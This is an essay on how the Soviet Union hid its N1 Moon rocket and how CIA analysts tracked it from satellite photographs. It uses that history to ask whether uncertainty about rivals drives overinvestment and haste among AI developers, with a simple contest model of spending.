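# Soviet secrecy about the N1 Moon rocket, and whether uncertainty about rivals drives the AI race

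## The two races and the question that links them

In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union raced to land the first person on the Moon. The United States ran its programme, Apollo, in public, while the Soviet Union kept its own secret. Apollo 11 landed two astronauts on 20 July 1969. The Soviet Moon rocket, the N1, was about the size of Apollo's Saturn V. It was launched four times between February 1969 and November 1972, and every launch failed. For twenty years after Apollo 11, Soviet officials denied that they had been competing.

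Companies that develop artificial intelligence are also in a race, and they too keep much of their work secret, so each has to guess how far along the others are. This uncertainty may make them spend too much and hurry, because a company that cannot see its rivals' progress will fear the worst. But many races are expensive and hasty for other reasons, so it takes some care to tell whether uncertainty is the cause.

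### From Kennedy's speech to Apollo 11

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957 and the first human in space, Yuri Gagarin, on 12 April 1961. The first American in space, Alan Shepard, followed on 5 May with a short flight that did not reach orbit. According to NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon*, President John F. Kennedy wanted a goal that Americans had a strong chance of reaching first, and a Moon landing looked like one. On 25 May he asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home before the decade was out. His proposed space package, which also funded satellites and a nuclear rocket, would cost $531 million in the first year and an estimated seven to nine billion dollars more over the next five years. Kennedy conceded that Americans ran an additional risk by making the attempt "in full view of the world".

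Soviet managers were among those watching. In May 1964 NASA fired a Saturn I rocket carrying a dummy Apollo spacecraft into orbit, and this alarmed them more than anything before it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race*. Until then they could treat the American timetable as tentative. Two months later Sergei Korolev, the chief designer of the largest Soviet rocket bureau, persuaded the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to back a project that could beat Apollo to the lunar surface. Khrushchev signed on 3 August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech. (A separate Soviet programme, Zond, aimed only to fly cosmonauts around the Moon and back, on a different rocket, the Proton.)

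The late start put the Soviet programme behind. Apollo 8 took three Americans into orbit around the Moon at Christmas 1968. On 3 July 1969, with Apollo 11 already on its launch pad, the second N1 fell back and exploded moments after lift-off. Seventeen days later Neil Armstrong stepped onto the Moon. Soviet officials did not announce the explosion. Lindroos's *The Soviet Manned Lunar Program* dates the official acknowledgement of the crewed lunar programme to 18 August 1989, in the newspaper *Izvestiya*.

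### What an AI developer can keep out of sight

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. The computer adjusts these weights automatically as it processes billions or trillions of examples supplied by the developer. This computation is called a training run. Its largest part, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). In post-training, the developer then repeatedly refines and tests the model until the results are good enough.

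Compute is the amount of computation a developer has available or uses, which depends on how many chips there are, how good they are and how long they run. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time, whether or not its developer has released it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares this ordinary usage with California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law that defines frontier models by compute, as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (a hundred trillion trillion). The difference between capability and compute matters to outsiders because large numbers of chips need buildings and electricity, which leave traces, while a model's capabilities leave hardly any until someone outside the developer uses it.

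A satellite could photograph an N1, which stood more than a hundred metres tall on an open launch pad, but a finished AI model is a file. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that available measurements of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong.

A developer also does not have to release a model as soon as it works. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further changes before it released GPT-4. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have used Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 before the public could, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), and a company may keep a model for its own use permanently. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), twenty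 researchers gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models able to do AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, and some interviewees saw pressure toward release from leaks, the industry's habit of boasting and the need for revenue.

Governments are not much better placed than competitors to know what AI companies have built. Regulators cannot independently establish which internal systems exist or what they can do, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), and only oversight could force companies to reveal the information that oversight requires. Companies have commercial reasons to keep that information private. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues want more disclosure, but they accept in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026)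 that details of how a company divides its compute could alert competitors to a new pre-training run well before release.

Secrecy creates an information gap, the difference between what a developer or state knows about its own progress and what its rival knows about it. In the Moon race the gap was lopsided because the United States published its progress and the Soviet Union did not. AI companies all hide some of their progress and have to guess at their rivals'.

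### Three things worth hiding

A competitor can hide a programme's existence or purpose, its progress, or its failure. These three kinds of secrecy lead a rival into different mistakes.

When a country hides a whole programme, its rival has to guess, and it assumes whatever seems plausible. In April 1961 a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the most senior kind of joint written judgement by the US intelligence agencies, gave about 1969 as the earliest date for a Soviet Moon landing. The agencies had no evidence of a landing programme, and the Soviets had not yet started one. *The Moon in the crosshairs*, in The Space Review, explains that the agencies assumed one because the Moon was the obvious goal. Later the opposite mistake, that the Russians had never raced, became common in the Western press, and even the television anchorman Walter Cronkite repeated it. It made the money spent on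 beating them look foolish. Newspapers had complained as early as 1963 that NASA was "racing itself", which was fair at the time but out of date a year later. Hiding only a programme's purpose causes a milder form of the same problem. American analysts could see a huge building site at the Soviet launch centre at Baikonur, and one of them concluded in 1964 that it was probably for a space station.

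Among AI companies, this kind of secrecy mostly covers details. No one doubts that the leading developers are training models, but outsiders may not know that a particular run has begun or what the developer plans to use the model for.

Hidden progress leads to mistakes about timing. A competitor may rush if it thinks its rival is closer than it is, or dawdle if it thinks the rival is further off. A developer that judges its competitors by the models they sell sees their progress as it stood some months ago, which is why *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models the AI race with a lag before a firm's internal capabilities become observable. A developer that knows about the lag will raise its estimate to compensate, but it has to guess by how much, and a nervous developer could easily raise it too far.

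When one side hides a failure, its rival keeps racing against a competitor that has fallen behind or dropped out. According to The Space Review, American analysts took the first N1 failure, in February 1969, for a launch that the Soviets had called off, although they allowed that a rocket might have been lost. The Soviet journalist Yaroslav Golovanov, quoted in Smithsonian magazine, thought that secrecy was at first meant to keep others from overtaking the Soviet Union and later to hide that they had. In AI, hidden failures would also distort estimates of speed. If companies announce their successful training runs and stay quiet about the failed ones, outsiders see only successes and will tend to overestimate how fast everyone else is moving.

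### Waste without secrets

Overinvestment here means spending more than a competitor would have chosen if it had known its rival's true position. Racing means shortening schedules or cutting safety work to finish before a rival. Either can happen without the other; for example, a government can overinvest in a programme without rushing it, and a company can save money by skipping a month of safety tests to finish first.

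Economists often use "overinvestment" more broadly, for spending above what would be best for society. In that sense, *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, puts AI investment at around 1.5 times the efficient level, and at around three times where demand responds less to price. The paper traces the excess to firms competing for a few dominant positions, which can happen without any uncertainty about rivals.

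A small calculation shows why. Two firms compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each gets a share of the market equal to its share of their combined spending. (This is a version of the contest that Gordon Tullock described in 1980, and Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, base their leading example on the same idea.) If the rival spends *y* billion, a firm that spends *x* billion ends up with

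100*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*

and does best when the last billion it spends brings in exactly one billion more of the market. That happens at *x* = 10√*y* − *y*. When both firms reason this way, each spends 25. They split the market in half, just as they would have if each had spent 1, and $50 billion has gone on the contest. Both knew exactly what the other was spending. Neither can escape alone, either: if one firm cut back to 1, the other's best reply would be to spend 9 and take nine tenths of the market.

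If the rival secretly spends 4 but the firm believes it spends 25, the firm spends 25 too. It would have spent 16 if it had known the truth, so it overinvests by 9.

Against a rival spending 64, the firm's best choice under the formula is again 16, because it can no longer win enough of the market to justify more. The firm spends most when the two look evenly matched. In this example, secrecy therefore raises spending when it makes a much weaker or much stronger rival look like an equal, and lowers it when it hides that a rival is an equal. Real races are more complicated, and the example exaggerates the waste, since a rocket or a trained model is usually worth something in itself. Even so, ignorance about a rival does not always make people spend more.

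In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms that observe each other perfectly still push a dangerous technology forward to a definite threshold, and slow news about the rival can lead them to go past it. Their paper begins with an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". On that account, the companies lack a guarantee that their rivals would pause too. Knowing how good a rival's current model is would not provide that guarantee, though any guarantee would need agreed checks that let each side confirm what the other is doing.

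### What would the rival have done had it known?

Testing each case requires knowing what the rival believed and what was true, then judging what the rival would have chosen had it known the truth. Only the difference between that choice and the real one counts as an effect of secrecy.

The last step is easy to skip. The Space Review asks whether Soviet actions altered Apollo's schedules or budgets, and whether fear of a Soviet propaganda victory ever compromised safety. A yes to either would not show that uncertainty was the cause, because people also react to things they know. For example, Korolev was able to win Khrushchev over in August 1964 partly because an Apollo spacecraft, though only a dummy, had flown openly. Had NASA hidden that flight, the Soviet landing programme might have started even later. Charnock and colleagues see a similar danger in AI, where a company that publicly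 revealed a big shift of compute towards its own internal research could push competitors to speed up theirs. They give no instance of this happening, but the possibility suggests that openness could also make rivals move faster.

When Kennedy decided to go to the Moon, the CIA had told his advisers that it did not know whether the Soviets were heading there, and in fact they had no landing programme. He would probably have made the same choice had he known this, if The Space Review is right that Apollo was a response to a perception of American weakness and that the most important intelligence was Gagarin's flight, which was no secret. Kennedy told Congress that America's eagerness in space "is not governed by the efforts of others", but this is weak evidence by itself, because a president asking for billions has reasons to say that and the same speech dwells on the Soviet lead in large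 rocket engines. Apollo's later budgets and schedules are harder to judge, because by then the Soviets did have a programme.

It is even harder to judge whether uncertainty drives the AI race. Historians can now read many of the estimates and memoranda that American officials read in the 1960s, but evidence of what one AI company believes about another's unreleased model comes mostly from interviews and leaks. An executive who says that a competitor is close behind may want money or lighter regulation. The best available evidence will often be what a developer did after a rival's secret came out. If its spending plans did not change, uncertainty about the rival was probably not driving them, although contracts already signed can hide a change of mind for a year or two.

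## How the Soviet Union hid the N1

When Kennedy announced his goal in May 1961, Soviet engineers were already working on the N1, but nobody had settled what it was for. Korolev wanted it for space stations and eventually a crewed flight to Mars. The Ministry of Defence, which was paying, saw no military use for so large a rocket and gave it little money. According to *Challenge to Apollo* (Siddiqi, 2000), a history published by NASA, Korolev's bureau asked for 45 million rubles for 1964 and got 23 million, and the engine maker got 20 million of the 50 million it needed. By early 1964 work on the rocket had stopped completely.

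Korolev saved the N1 by finding it a mission, a Moon landing. He proposed the landing to Khrushchev in June 1963, at a price of ten to twelve billion rubles, and Khrushchev said only that he would think about it. That October Khrushchev told journalists in Moscow that his country had no current plan to send cosmonauts to the Moon, which was true. In March 1964 Korolev apparently got a verbal promise from him, but nothing followed. On 25 May Korolev drafted a desperate letter to Leonid Brezhnev, then the senior party official for space, about the time the country was wasting.

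Three days later the dummy Apollo went into orbit. Judging by these dates, the American flight did not give Khrushchev the idea of racing, though it probably helped turn a neglected promise into a decree. The decree of 3 August called for a landing in 1967 or 1968, close to the fiftieth anniversary of the Russian Revolution. Because the decree was secret, Khrushchev's statement of October 1963 stayed on the record after it was no longer true.

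### Rival designers and a thirty-engine rocket

Soviet design bureaus feuded like rival companies, although the space programme looked centralised from outside. The worst feud was between Korolev and Valentin Glushko, the country's leading designer of rocket engines. Glushko wanted propellants that could be stored at ordinary temperatures. They were poisonous, but they suited missiles that had to stand ready for months. Korolev wanted to burn fuel with liquid oxygen, which has to stay extremely cold but gives more lift. In the summer of 1962 a commission backed the engines of Nikolai Kuznetsov, a newcomer to rockets who was willing to use liquid oxygen. Glushko refused to help with the N1 and allied with Korolev's other great rival, Vladimir Chelomey.

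Kuznetsov's engines were advanced but small. Each gave about 150 tonnes of thrust, compared with roughly 690 for each of the Saturn V's main engines, so the N1's first stage needed thirty of them, with 24 in an outer ring and six inside it. An automatic control system called KORD monitored all thirty. If one failed, KORD also shut down the engine opposite to keep the thrust even.

Firing the whole stage on the ground would have shown how its thirty engines behaved together, but this needed a large and expensive test stand, and Korolev decided not to build one. According to Smithsonian magazine, his deputy Leonid Voskresensky argued with him so fiercely about the decision that Korolev threatened to beat him with a stick. Korolev later apologised, but Voskresensky resigned in 1964.

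The August 1964 decree assigned the landing to Korolev and the flight around the Moon to Chelomey. In October 1965 a second decree moved the spacecraft for the circumlunar flight to Korolev's bureau but kept Chelomey's Proton as its rocket. The Soviet Union went on paying for two largely separate lunar programmes. Korolev died three months after the second decree, and his successor, Vasily Mishin, had less authority. In 1967 Chelomey and Glushko won approval for a Moon rocket of their own, the UR-700, which the government soon dropped.

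Soviet planners knew far more about Apollo than the Americans knew about the N1, but they still misjudged when Apollo would reach the Moon. By March 1968 they expected their own landing in 1970 or 1971, partly because most officials thought NASA would miss Kennedy's deadline. Nikolai Kamanin, the air force general who oversaw the cosmonauts, had recorded the American plans for 1969 in his diary. But Soviet spacecraft often failed in testing, and according to Siddiqi's NASA history, officials assumed that American ones would too.

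Apollo 8 ended that hope. At a meeting on 10 January 1969, some of the senior designers openly admitted that the Soviet Union could no longer land first, which insiders had privately accepted for more than a year. None of the first four N1s could lift the 95 tonnes needed for even a minimal landing, and no lander was finished. The designers kept this to themselves and went on preparing the first launch.

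### Four launches, four failures

*Yes, There Was a Moon Race* (1990), by the NASA engineer James Oberg in Air & Space Forces Magazine, was one of the early accounts in English to draw on Soviet disclosures. It got the main story right, including the two separate programmes and the struggle between the designers. But Oberg was writing within months of the first revelations, and later histories correct many of his details. For example, he took the UR-700 for an early name of the Proton and described three of the four launches wrongly.

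Before the launch of 21 February 1969, the commander of the launch centre refused to approve it because of faults in both the rocket and the ground equipment, but he gave way under pressure. KORD wrongly shut down two healthy engines at about the time of ignition, though the other 28 could still carry the rocket. Vibration then broke small pipes in the engine bay, and a fire started after about 55 seconds. It burned through some cables, and the short circuit made KORD switch off every remaining engine at 68.7 seconds. The rocket came down some fifty kilometres away. Siddiqi's NASA history bases this sequence on radio data and wreckage, and notes that published accounts conflict. Mishin first blamed the electrical generators, but searchers found both in the debris, still working. He told his engineers that such a failure was normal for a first launch.

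The next attempt, on 3 July, lasted only seconds, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Largest explosion in space history rocks Tyuratam*. An oxygen pump in one of the first-stage engines blew up as the rocket left the pad, and nearly all the other engines shut down. The N1 rose about 180 metres and fell back. The explosion was equivalent to an estimated 250 tons of TNT, according to Smithsonian magazine. Oberg instead wrote that the rocket blew up during the countdown because of a pump in its second stage.

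Engineers then changed the control system so that it could not cut off the engines during the first fifty seconds, which would at least let a failing rocket get clear of the launch pad. According to RussianSpaceWeb, they still had nowhere to fire a complete first stage. On 27 June 1971 the engines ran, but their exhausts made the rocket roll faster than its steering could counter, and it broke up after about fifty seconds. It had flown from the second pad and came down clear of it. Oberg correctly blamed the roll, but he wrote that the rocket fell on the newly rebuilt pad and wrecked it again.

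The last N1, launched on 23 November 1972, got the furthest. The plan was to send a spacecraft into orbit around the Moon and return part of it to Earth. The rocket carried a mock-up of the lander because it could not lift both the spacecraft and a real lander. At 90 seconds the control system shut down the six inner engines, as planned. The sudden stop sent a shock through the propellant lines, which burst and started a fire. According to the launch database Next Spaceflight, the first stage began to break up at 107 seconds and all signals ended at 110. Oberg also gave 107 seconds, but as the time when the stage finished a successful burn.

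Mishin's engineers had two improved rockets nearly ready when the government replaced him with Glushko in May 1974. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Glushko cancelled the N1 on his first day. Enthusiasm for it had been fading for some time, partly because of the cost, which Mishin put at under three billion rubles and others at 4.5 billion. Landing a cosmonaut years after Apollo would also have won little glory. In Oberg's account, it would have proved that the Soviet Union had been racing all along, with an inferior programme. If so, the secrecy gave officials another reason to abandon a rocket that might by then have worked. Workers broke up the remaining N1s, and pieces were used as sheds and shelters around Baikonur.

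### Names, cover stories and silence

Much of the concealment was routine. Design bureaus had numbers instead of names, and the Soviet press called Korolev only "the chief designer" until his death in January 1966, according to The Space Review's *The Soviet space program as seen from Washington, 1964–1968*. When he visited Czechoslovakia in the summer of 1964, the authorities would not let him sign the guest book of the Czechoslovak party's Central Committee. Newspapers guessed that other scientists were the chief designer. Korolev's biographer, the journalist Golovanov, thought he secretly enjoyed their mistakes.

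Spacecraft in orbit were harder to hide because other countries could track them. The Soviet Union therefore gave them harmless names, usually Kosmos, a label it used for all sorts of satellites. In October 1967, two new Soyuz spacecraft docked automatically as Kosmos 186 and Kosmos 188. In 1970 and 1971, the Soviet Union tested its lunar lander in Earth orbit as Kosmos 379, 398 and 434. It officially described another lunar test, Kosmos 382, as scientific research.

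The way the Soviet Union named spacecraft could also hide failures. The Soviet press announced Zond 5, in September 1968, only after the spacecraft had left Earth orbit for the Moon. Three of the four earlier attempts in that series had failed outright and were never given the Zond name, so anyone counting the announced flights would have thought the programme far more reliable than it was. Zond 5 came down in the Indian Ocean, where the recovery crew covered the capsule with a tarpaulin. In Bombay, their colleagues packed it in a container to disguise its shape.

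The Soviet Union never needed a cover name for the N1 because the rocket never reached orbit. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the leadership had to consider before the first launch whether to make the rocket public. It kept quiet, and after the launch failed, it no longer had to decide.

The American astronaut Frank Borman, who had flown on Apollo 8, was in Moscow on a goodwill visit at the time of the 3 July explosion. The next evening he attended the Independence Day party at the US embassy, where the cosmonauts were gloomy and said little. A day later a journalist asked Kamanin whether the Soviet Union would try to reach the Moon before Apollo 11. Kamanin and the cosmonauts would neither confirm nor deny it, although Kamanin had already written in his diary that the explosion had set the Soviets back by a year or more.

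Officials had prepared their denial before Apollo 11 flew. At the January 1969 meeting, Yuri Mozzhorin, who ran the space industry's main research institute, suggested giving the circumlunar flights a "scientific flavor", as if the country had higher aims than winning a race. Soviet spokesmen took up that line over the following months. In May the government went further and officially stated that it would use robots rather than risk lives by sending cosmonauts to the Moon, according to *The real conspiracy* (2017) on Moon Hoax Debunked, a blog that answers claims that NASA faked the landings. If the date is right, engineers were preparing the second N1 at the time.

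After the American landing, Soviet officials dismissed sending people to the Moon as costly, dangerous and of marginal value. Their story was plausible partly because the Soviet Union was exploring the Moon with robots. In 1970 one probe brought back lunar soil and another put a remote-controlled rover on the surface. Glushko, whose staff wrote the official space histories, made sure the histories left Mishin out.

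### Why they hid it, and what it cost them

Golovanov's remark about the Soviets hiding that they had been overtaken fits the years after 1969, but it does not explain why the N1 was already secret in 1964, when the Soviet Union still led in space. The simplest explanation is that the same organisations built space rockets and nuclear missiles, and the armed forces ran most of the space programme. Launch centres and engine factories were therefore military sites, even when the rocket was not a weapon.

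Secrecy about missiles could also hide weakness. In September 1963 Khrushchev was considering Kennedy's proposal for a joint Moon expedition. His generals disliked the idea because it would expose their secrets, and his son Sergei, then an engineer in Chelomey's bureau, also argued against it. According to Siddiqi, Khrushchev replied that "our secrets will not be secrets forever", and that the country now had enough missiles for the Americans to know it was strong. This implies that a few years earlier it did not have enough, and that an open programme might have revealed this.

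Prestige was another reason for secrecy. The leadership announced flights only after they had succeeded, so it could present each one as a triumph and never had to explain a delay. Secrecy certainly protected the people in charge too, though no surviving order seems to give that as a reason for it. By September 1968 the N1 had missed three deadlines set by the party's Central Committee, and a bulldozer had once cut the launch pad's main power supply, but nobody outside the programme could ask who was responsible.

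Mishin later told *Pravda* that "monopolism and excessive secrecy, nepotism and political chicanery" had held back the Soviet space programme. He had reason to spread the blame, since all four N1s failed while he was in charge. Siddiqi puts more weight on the late start, divided management and shortage of money. Secrecy caused none of these directly, and an equally secret programme had put Gagarin into orbit.

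Secrecy made the Soviet decrees easier to ignore, because few people knew about them. NASA's deadline had been announced to Congress on live television, and the agency had to defend its budget every year in front of Congress and the newspapers. In the draft letter of May 1964, Korolev complained that the defence ministry had cut the N1's construction money for that year from eleven million rubles to seven and then to four, despite official decrees. Orders had gone unfulfilled for more than two years, he wrote, and "no one is questioned about it".

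The Soviet Union also lost credit for what it did achieve. Siddiqi argues that because of secrecy, scarce film and the lack of advance warning, Westerners remember even Sputnik and Gagarin's flight as something between propaganda and speculation.

### What came out after 1989

When Glushko died in January 1989, Sergei Leskov, the science correspondent of *Izvestiya*, had been trying for some time to publish an essay on the lunar programme, but state censors kept refusing it. It finally appeared that August with a senior minister's personal permission, according to Siddiqi (2014) in *Fighting Each Other*. Few Soviet readers had heard of the N1. Leskov recalled that even at the height of Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness, getting the essay into print took great effort.

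After that the story came out quickly. Engineers whose names had been secret gave interviews, and Mishin told his side. In late 1989 American engineers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology saw a Soviet lunar lander at the Moscow Aviation Institute, which made it hard to keep claiming that there had been no race.

Photographs of the N1 have taken much longer to emerge. The first taken from the ground, released in 1989, were grainy. Better ones still appear every few years, according to The Space Review's *Big little rocket*. Around 2017 the researcher Pavel Shubin found a 1969 album from Mishin's bureau in a Russian state archive. It held a couple of dozen photographs of the first full-size test model. Shubin published most of them, and another enthusiast later posted better scans online, including several that Shubin had left out. Siddiqi told The Space Review that the bureau had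 made two more albums, in full colour, and that its successor company, Energia, never gave them to the archive. They reportedly hold about a hundred good photographs, and they are still classified.

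## How American analysts tracked the N1

The CIA had a photograph of the N1 by December 1967, but the Soviet public did not see one until 1989. For four years before the CIA got its photograph, its analysts had followed the rocket by watching workers build its launch site at Baikonur, which the CIA called Tyuratam. They recognized the size of the project early and judged its timing fairly well, but they had much more trouble working out its purpose and missed its first launch completely.

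### What the satellites and listening posts could see

Most of the evidence came from two kinds of photographic satellite, both of which sent their film back to Earth. CORONA's camera swept from side to side and covered a huge area in little detail. One pass could photograph all of Tyuratam, including its buildings and launch sites, but the smallest objects visible were about the size of a car. GAMBIT, added in the summer of 1963, photographed a narrow strip in three or four times as much detail. One GAMBIT pass covered less than half of the main launch centre, so it could easily miss what the analysts most wanted to see. The historians Dwayne Day and Asif Siddiqi describe both systems in Spaceflight (2003), drawing on declassified reports and interviews with retired analysts.

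The other evidence came from rockets in flight. The US Air Force had a powerful radar in Turkey, and stations in Turkey and Iran picked up telemetry, the measurements a rocket radios to its engineers. Analysts could learn a great deal from a successful flight. *Monitoring the Soviet space program* (Pesavento, 2012) describes a report by the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign signals, on a Proton rocket that launched a Moon probe in 1972. The agency's analysts timed the steps of the launch, from ignition to the release of the probe, to hundredths of a second.

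A rocket that had not flown sent no telemetry, though, and Soviet crews did most of their launch preparations indoors. Spies might have supplied the missing information, but David Doyle never heard of any human source at the launch site. He was one of fewer than a dozen people who concentrated on Soviet missiles at the National Photographic Interpretation Center, which studied the satellite film. If the CIA had a source, he told Day and Siddiqi, "it wasn't getting down to us."

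The interpreters studied buildings and looked for what they called signatures, features that indicated what a site was for. A pit to carry hot exhaust away from a launch pad, for example, was a signature of a rocket launch site. Space rockets and long-range missiles were similar, but space rockets needed extra buildings where crews could prepare the payload, while the early missiles had heavily guarded warhead stores nearby. By 1962 the Soviets were also moving their missiles into underground silos, which made the two kinds of site easier to tell apart. The method worked best on familiar kinds of facility. A new kind had no known signature, so the interpreters had to identify it by comparing its parts with other sites.

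### From barracks to Complex J

In the summer of 1963, CORONA photographs showed workers starting on two new sites at Tyuratam and putting up H-shaped barracks. According to *The Secret at Complex J* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Soviet construction there usually began with housing for the builders, followed by concrete plants and supply yards, and then a huge excavation. The barracks therefore meant that a large workforce was coming but did not show what it would build, and the photo interpreters labelled the place a "new support area".

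The site's location was more helpful. It was about four kilometres from the support buildings of Complex A, the pad that had launched Sputnik and Gagarin, and a long way from the missile silos. "We started thinking space to begin with," Doyle recalled. By early 1964 the builders had three concrete plants running and had dug foundations for something very large. They also seemed to be cutting a dirt road towards Complex A. It would be under four kilometres long, compared with 19 for the existing road, so people would evidently need to travel between the two sites often.

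In April 1964 the interpreters concluded that the site was a launch complex and named it Complex J, using the next free letter in the CIA's alphabetical list. Two enormous buildings were going up there. In September they saw a new railway line and the start of a massive pit. Soviet sources date the start of work on the first launch pad to that month, so the satellites photographed it within weeks.

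The interpreters called Complex J a launch complex before the Soviets had dug a launch pad. Analysts at CIA headquarters, who combined photographs with other evidence, thought it was their job to assign such labels. In the same dispute, headquarters let the interpreters count the tanks at a Soviet base but not call them a battalion. In October 1964 a headquarters report still held that it was too early to call Complex J a launch site. Headquarters also asked whether the complex might be for missiles. The interpreters compared it with known silos and replied that the pit was much bigger than any silo excavation, and that the scale of the work suggested a large research or space programme.

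By elimination, Complex J was for a very large space rocket. In January 1965 a National Intelligence Estimate put the rocket's thrust at about five million pounds (about 2,300 tonnes), compared with 7.5 million pounds for Apollo's Saturn V. The analysts thought the rocket might be meant for a space station but could also be used for a Moon landing.

### What the concrete gave away

During 1965, interpreters used satellite images to measure the pit for the first pad, which was more than 200 metres long, 150 metres wide and about 40 metres deep. According to the CIA's *Briefing Board Highlights* (1965), a one-page note from 30 August, the pit for a second pad was by then about as deep. Soviet sources date the start of the second pad to February 1966, so they may be counting from when concrete was first poured rather than when digging began.

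In October the CIA finished a detailed study of the whole complex. Its analysts measured the rocket assembly building at 243 metres long and 53 metres high, and thought it was probably the second largest building in the world, after the one NASA was using for the Saturn V. Russian sources give 240 metres by 60. The analysts noticed water mains running to the pads and correctly concluded that the pads would be water-cooled. They expected the first launch no earlier than January 1967.

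The analysts did worse at working out how the Soviets would use the buildings. Workers had dug two parallel trenches, about 18 metres apart, that curved gently from the assembly building towards the pads. The analysts took them for the foundations of rails that would carry a tall tower with the rocket standing upright inside it. They thought the curve "practically ruled out" moving the rocket on its side. But the Soviets did move the N1 on its side, by rail, as they moved all their rockets. Korolev had wanted to assemble it upright, as NASA did, but that would have required a building at least 160 metres tall, and early in 1963 he gave up the idea as too expensive.

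The analysts made a similar mistake about testing. Before NASA flew a Saturn V, it bolted the first stage to a stand and fired all its engines together. The analysts could not find a Soviet equivalent of that stand. Then they noticed that the pads at Complex J were almost the same size as NASA's test stand in Alabama, and concluded that the pads would double as test stands. Sayre Stevens, a CIA space analyst, remembered the reasoning as "if they didn't have a static test stand then there's something wrong".

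This reasoning was flawed because Korolev had decided to skip the test. Stevens had considered a similar possibility in 1964, when he wondered whether the Soviets might avoid the big test by strapping together smaller missiles they had already flown. He dropped the idea after NASA's booster expert told him it could not work because so many engines would interfere with one another. Judging by what later happened to the N1's thirty engines, the expert was right about the engineering, but that did not mean the Soviets wouldn't try it.

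Some analysts also made the mistake of judging Soviet sites by American safety standards. Doyle remembered a dispute over a Soviet facility that photo-interpreters had correctly identified as a rocket test site. Other analysts objected that it was too close to occupied buildings. It may have been the site at Zagorsk, near Moscow, where engineers tested the N1's engines and upper stages.

Stevens blamed himself, telling Day that he had been "over-influenced by the visibility of NASA's stuff". He looked in the Soviet Union for the steps that NASA thought necessary, and took their absence as a sign that the Soviets were doing something else.

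### A budget worked out from buildings

The October 1965 study also estimated the cost of the whole Soviet programme. The analysts used a Soviet document from 1959 to work out what each building they had measured would cost in roubles, then converted the figures to dollars using a CIA report on exchange rates. They concluded that Complex J would cost $300 million to $360 million, or 70 to 85 per cent of the cost of the Saturn V's launch site in Florida.

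The next step was an analogy. The Florida site had taken slightly more than 2 per cent of Apollo's $20 billion budget. If Complex J took 2 to 3 per cent of the Soviet programme's budget, then the whole programme would cost somewhere between

$300 million ÷ 0.03 = $10 billion

and

$360 million ÷ 0.02 = $18 billion.

The analogy with NASA assumed that the Soviets divided their money the same way, and this assumption affected the estimate more than the measurements did. The high estimate of the buildings' cost was only 20 per cent above the low one, but lowering the launch site's assumed share of spending from 3 per cent to 2 per cent raises the estimated total by half. A programme that saves money on testing, spare rockets and engineers will spend a larger share on its launch site, because the pads and the assembly building still have to be a certain size. If the true share was 6 per cent,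 the same buildings would imply a programme of only $5–6 billion.

The real cost was probably below the CIA's range. If the N1 cost between three and 4.5 billion roubles, as later accounts suggest, each rouble would need to have been worth between $2.20 and $3.30 for the total to reach even $10 billion. The official rate was about $1.11, but official rates were a poor guide to what a rouble could buy, so it is hard to say how far off the CIA was. Still, the analysts' summary that the scale of Complex J suggested "a program comparable in size to the U.S. Apollo program" looks too generous. The launch site was comparable to Apollo's, but much of the rest of the program, including the test stand, was missing.

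The CIA's *The Soviet Space Program* (1969), the National Intelligence Estimate for that year, put spending on the entire Soviet space effort at the equivalent of $1.4 billion in 1962, $4.5 billion in 1965 and $6.4 billion in 1968. These figures included military satellites, and the analysts admitted that they could not clearly separate military from civilian spending.

### The rocket on the pad

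Until early 1966 the analysts pictured the N1's pad as a larger version of Gagarin's, with the rocket hanging over the edge of a single exhaust pit. In February, GAMBIT photographs showed a five-storey concrete structure inside the pit, with three flame trenches leading out from a hole in the middle. That year the analysts raised their estimate of the rocket's thrust. Day and Siddiqi suggest that the analysts may have measured the openings for the exhaust and guessed how wide a rocket would fit above them. By March 1967 the official estimate was 8–16 million pounds, and the upper figure was more than twice the Saturn V's thrust.

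The analysts had called the missing rocket "Big Mother" until a superior told them to stop. They finally saw it in December 1967. A GAMBIT satellite first photographed a huge transporter near the assembly building. CORONA film from 11 December then showed a gleaming white object, shaped like a rifle bullet, on the first pad. The rocket's official name was the "J vehicle", but many people at the interpretation centre called it the "Jay-bird".

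The N1 that CORONA photographed was a full-size model that would never fly. Soviet crews had taken it to the pad in late November to practise handling it, and they took it back indoors on 12 December, one day after the CORONA pass. They did not bring out a rocket that could fly until the following May. A week or two of cloud could therefore have delayed the discovery by months.

The CIA measured the N1 in pairs of photographs and put its height at 102.1 metres, 3 per cent less than the true 105.3 metres. A photograph from above could also show how wide each stage was, but not how many engines were underneath, so the analysts had to guess the rocket's thrust. They were still guessing after three launches. In their July 1971 estimate, they acknowledged that every figure for the rocket's capabilities came from photographs, according to The Space Review's *Peeking behind the iron curtain*, which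 covers passages that the government released later.

### The estimates beside the record

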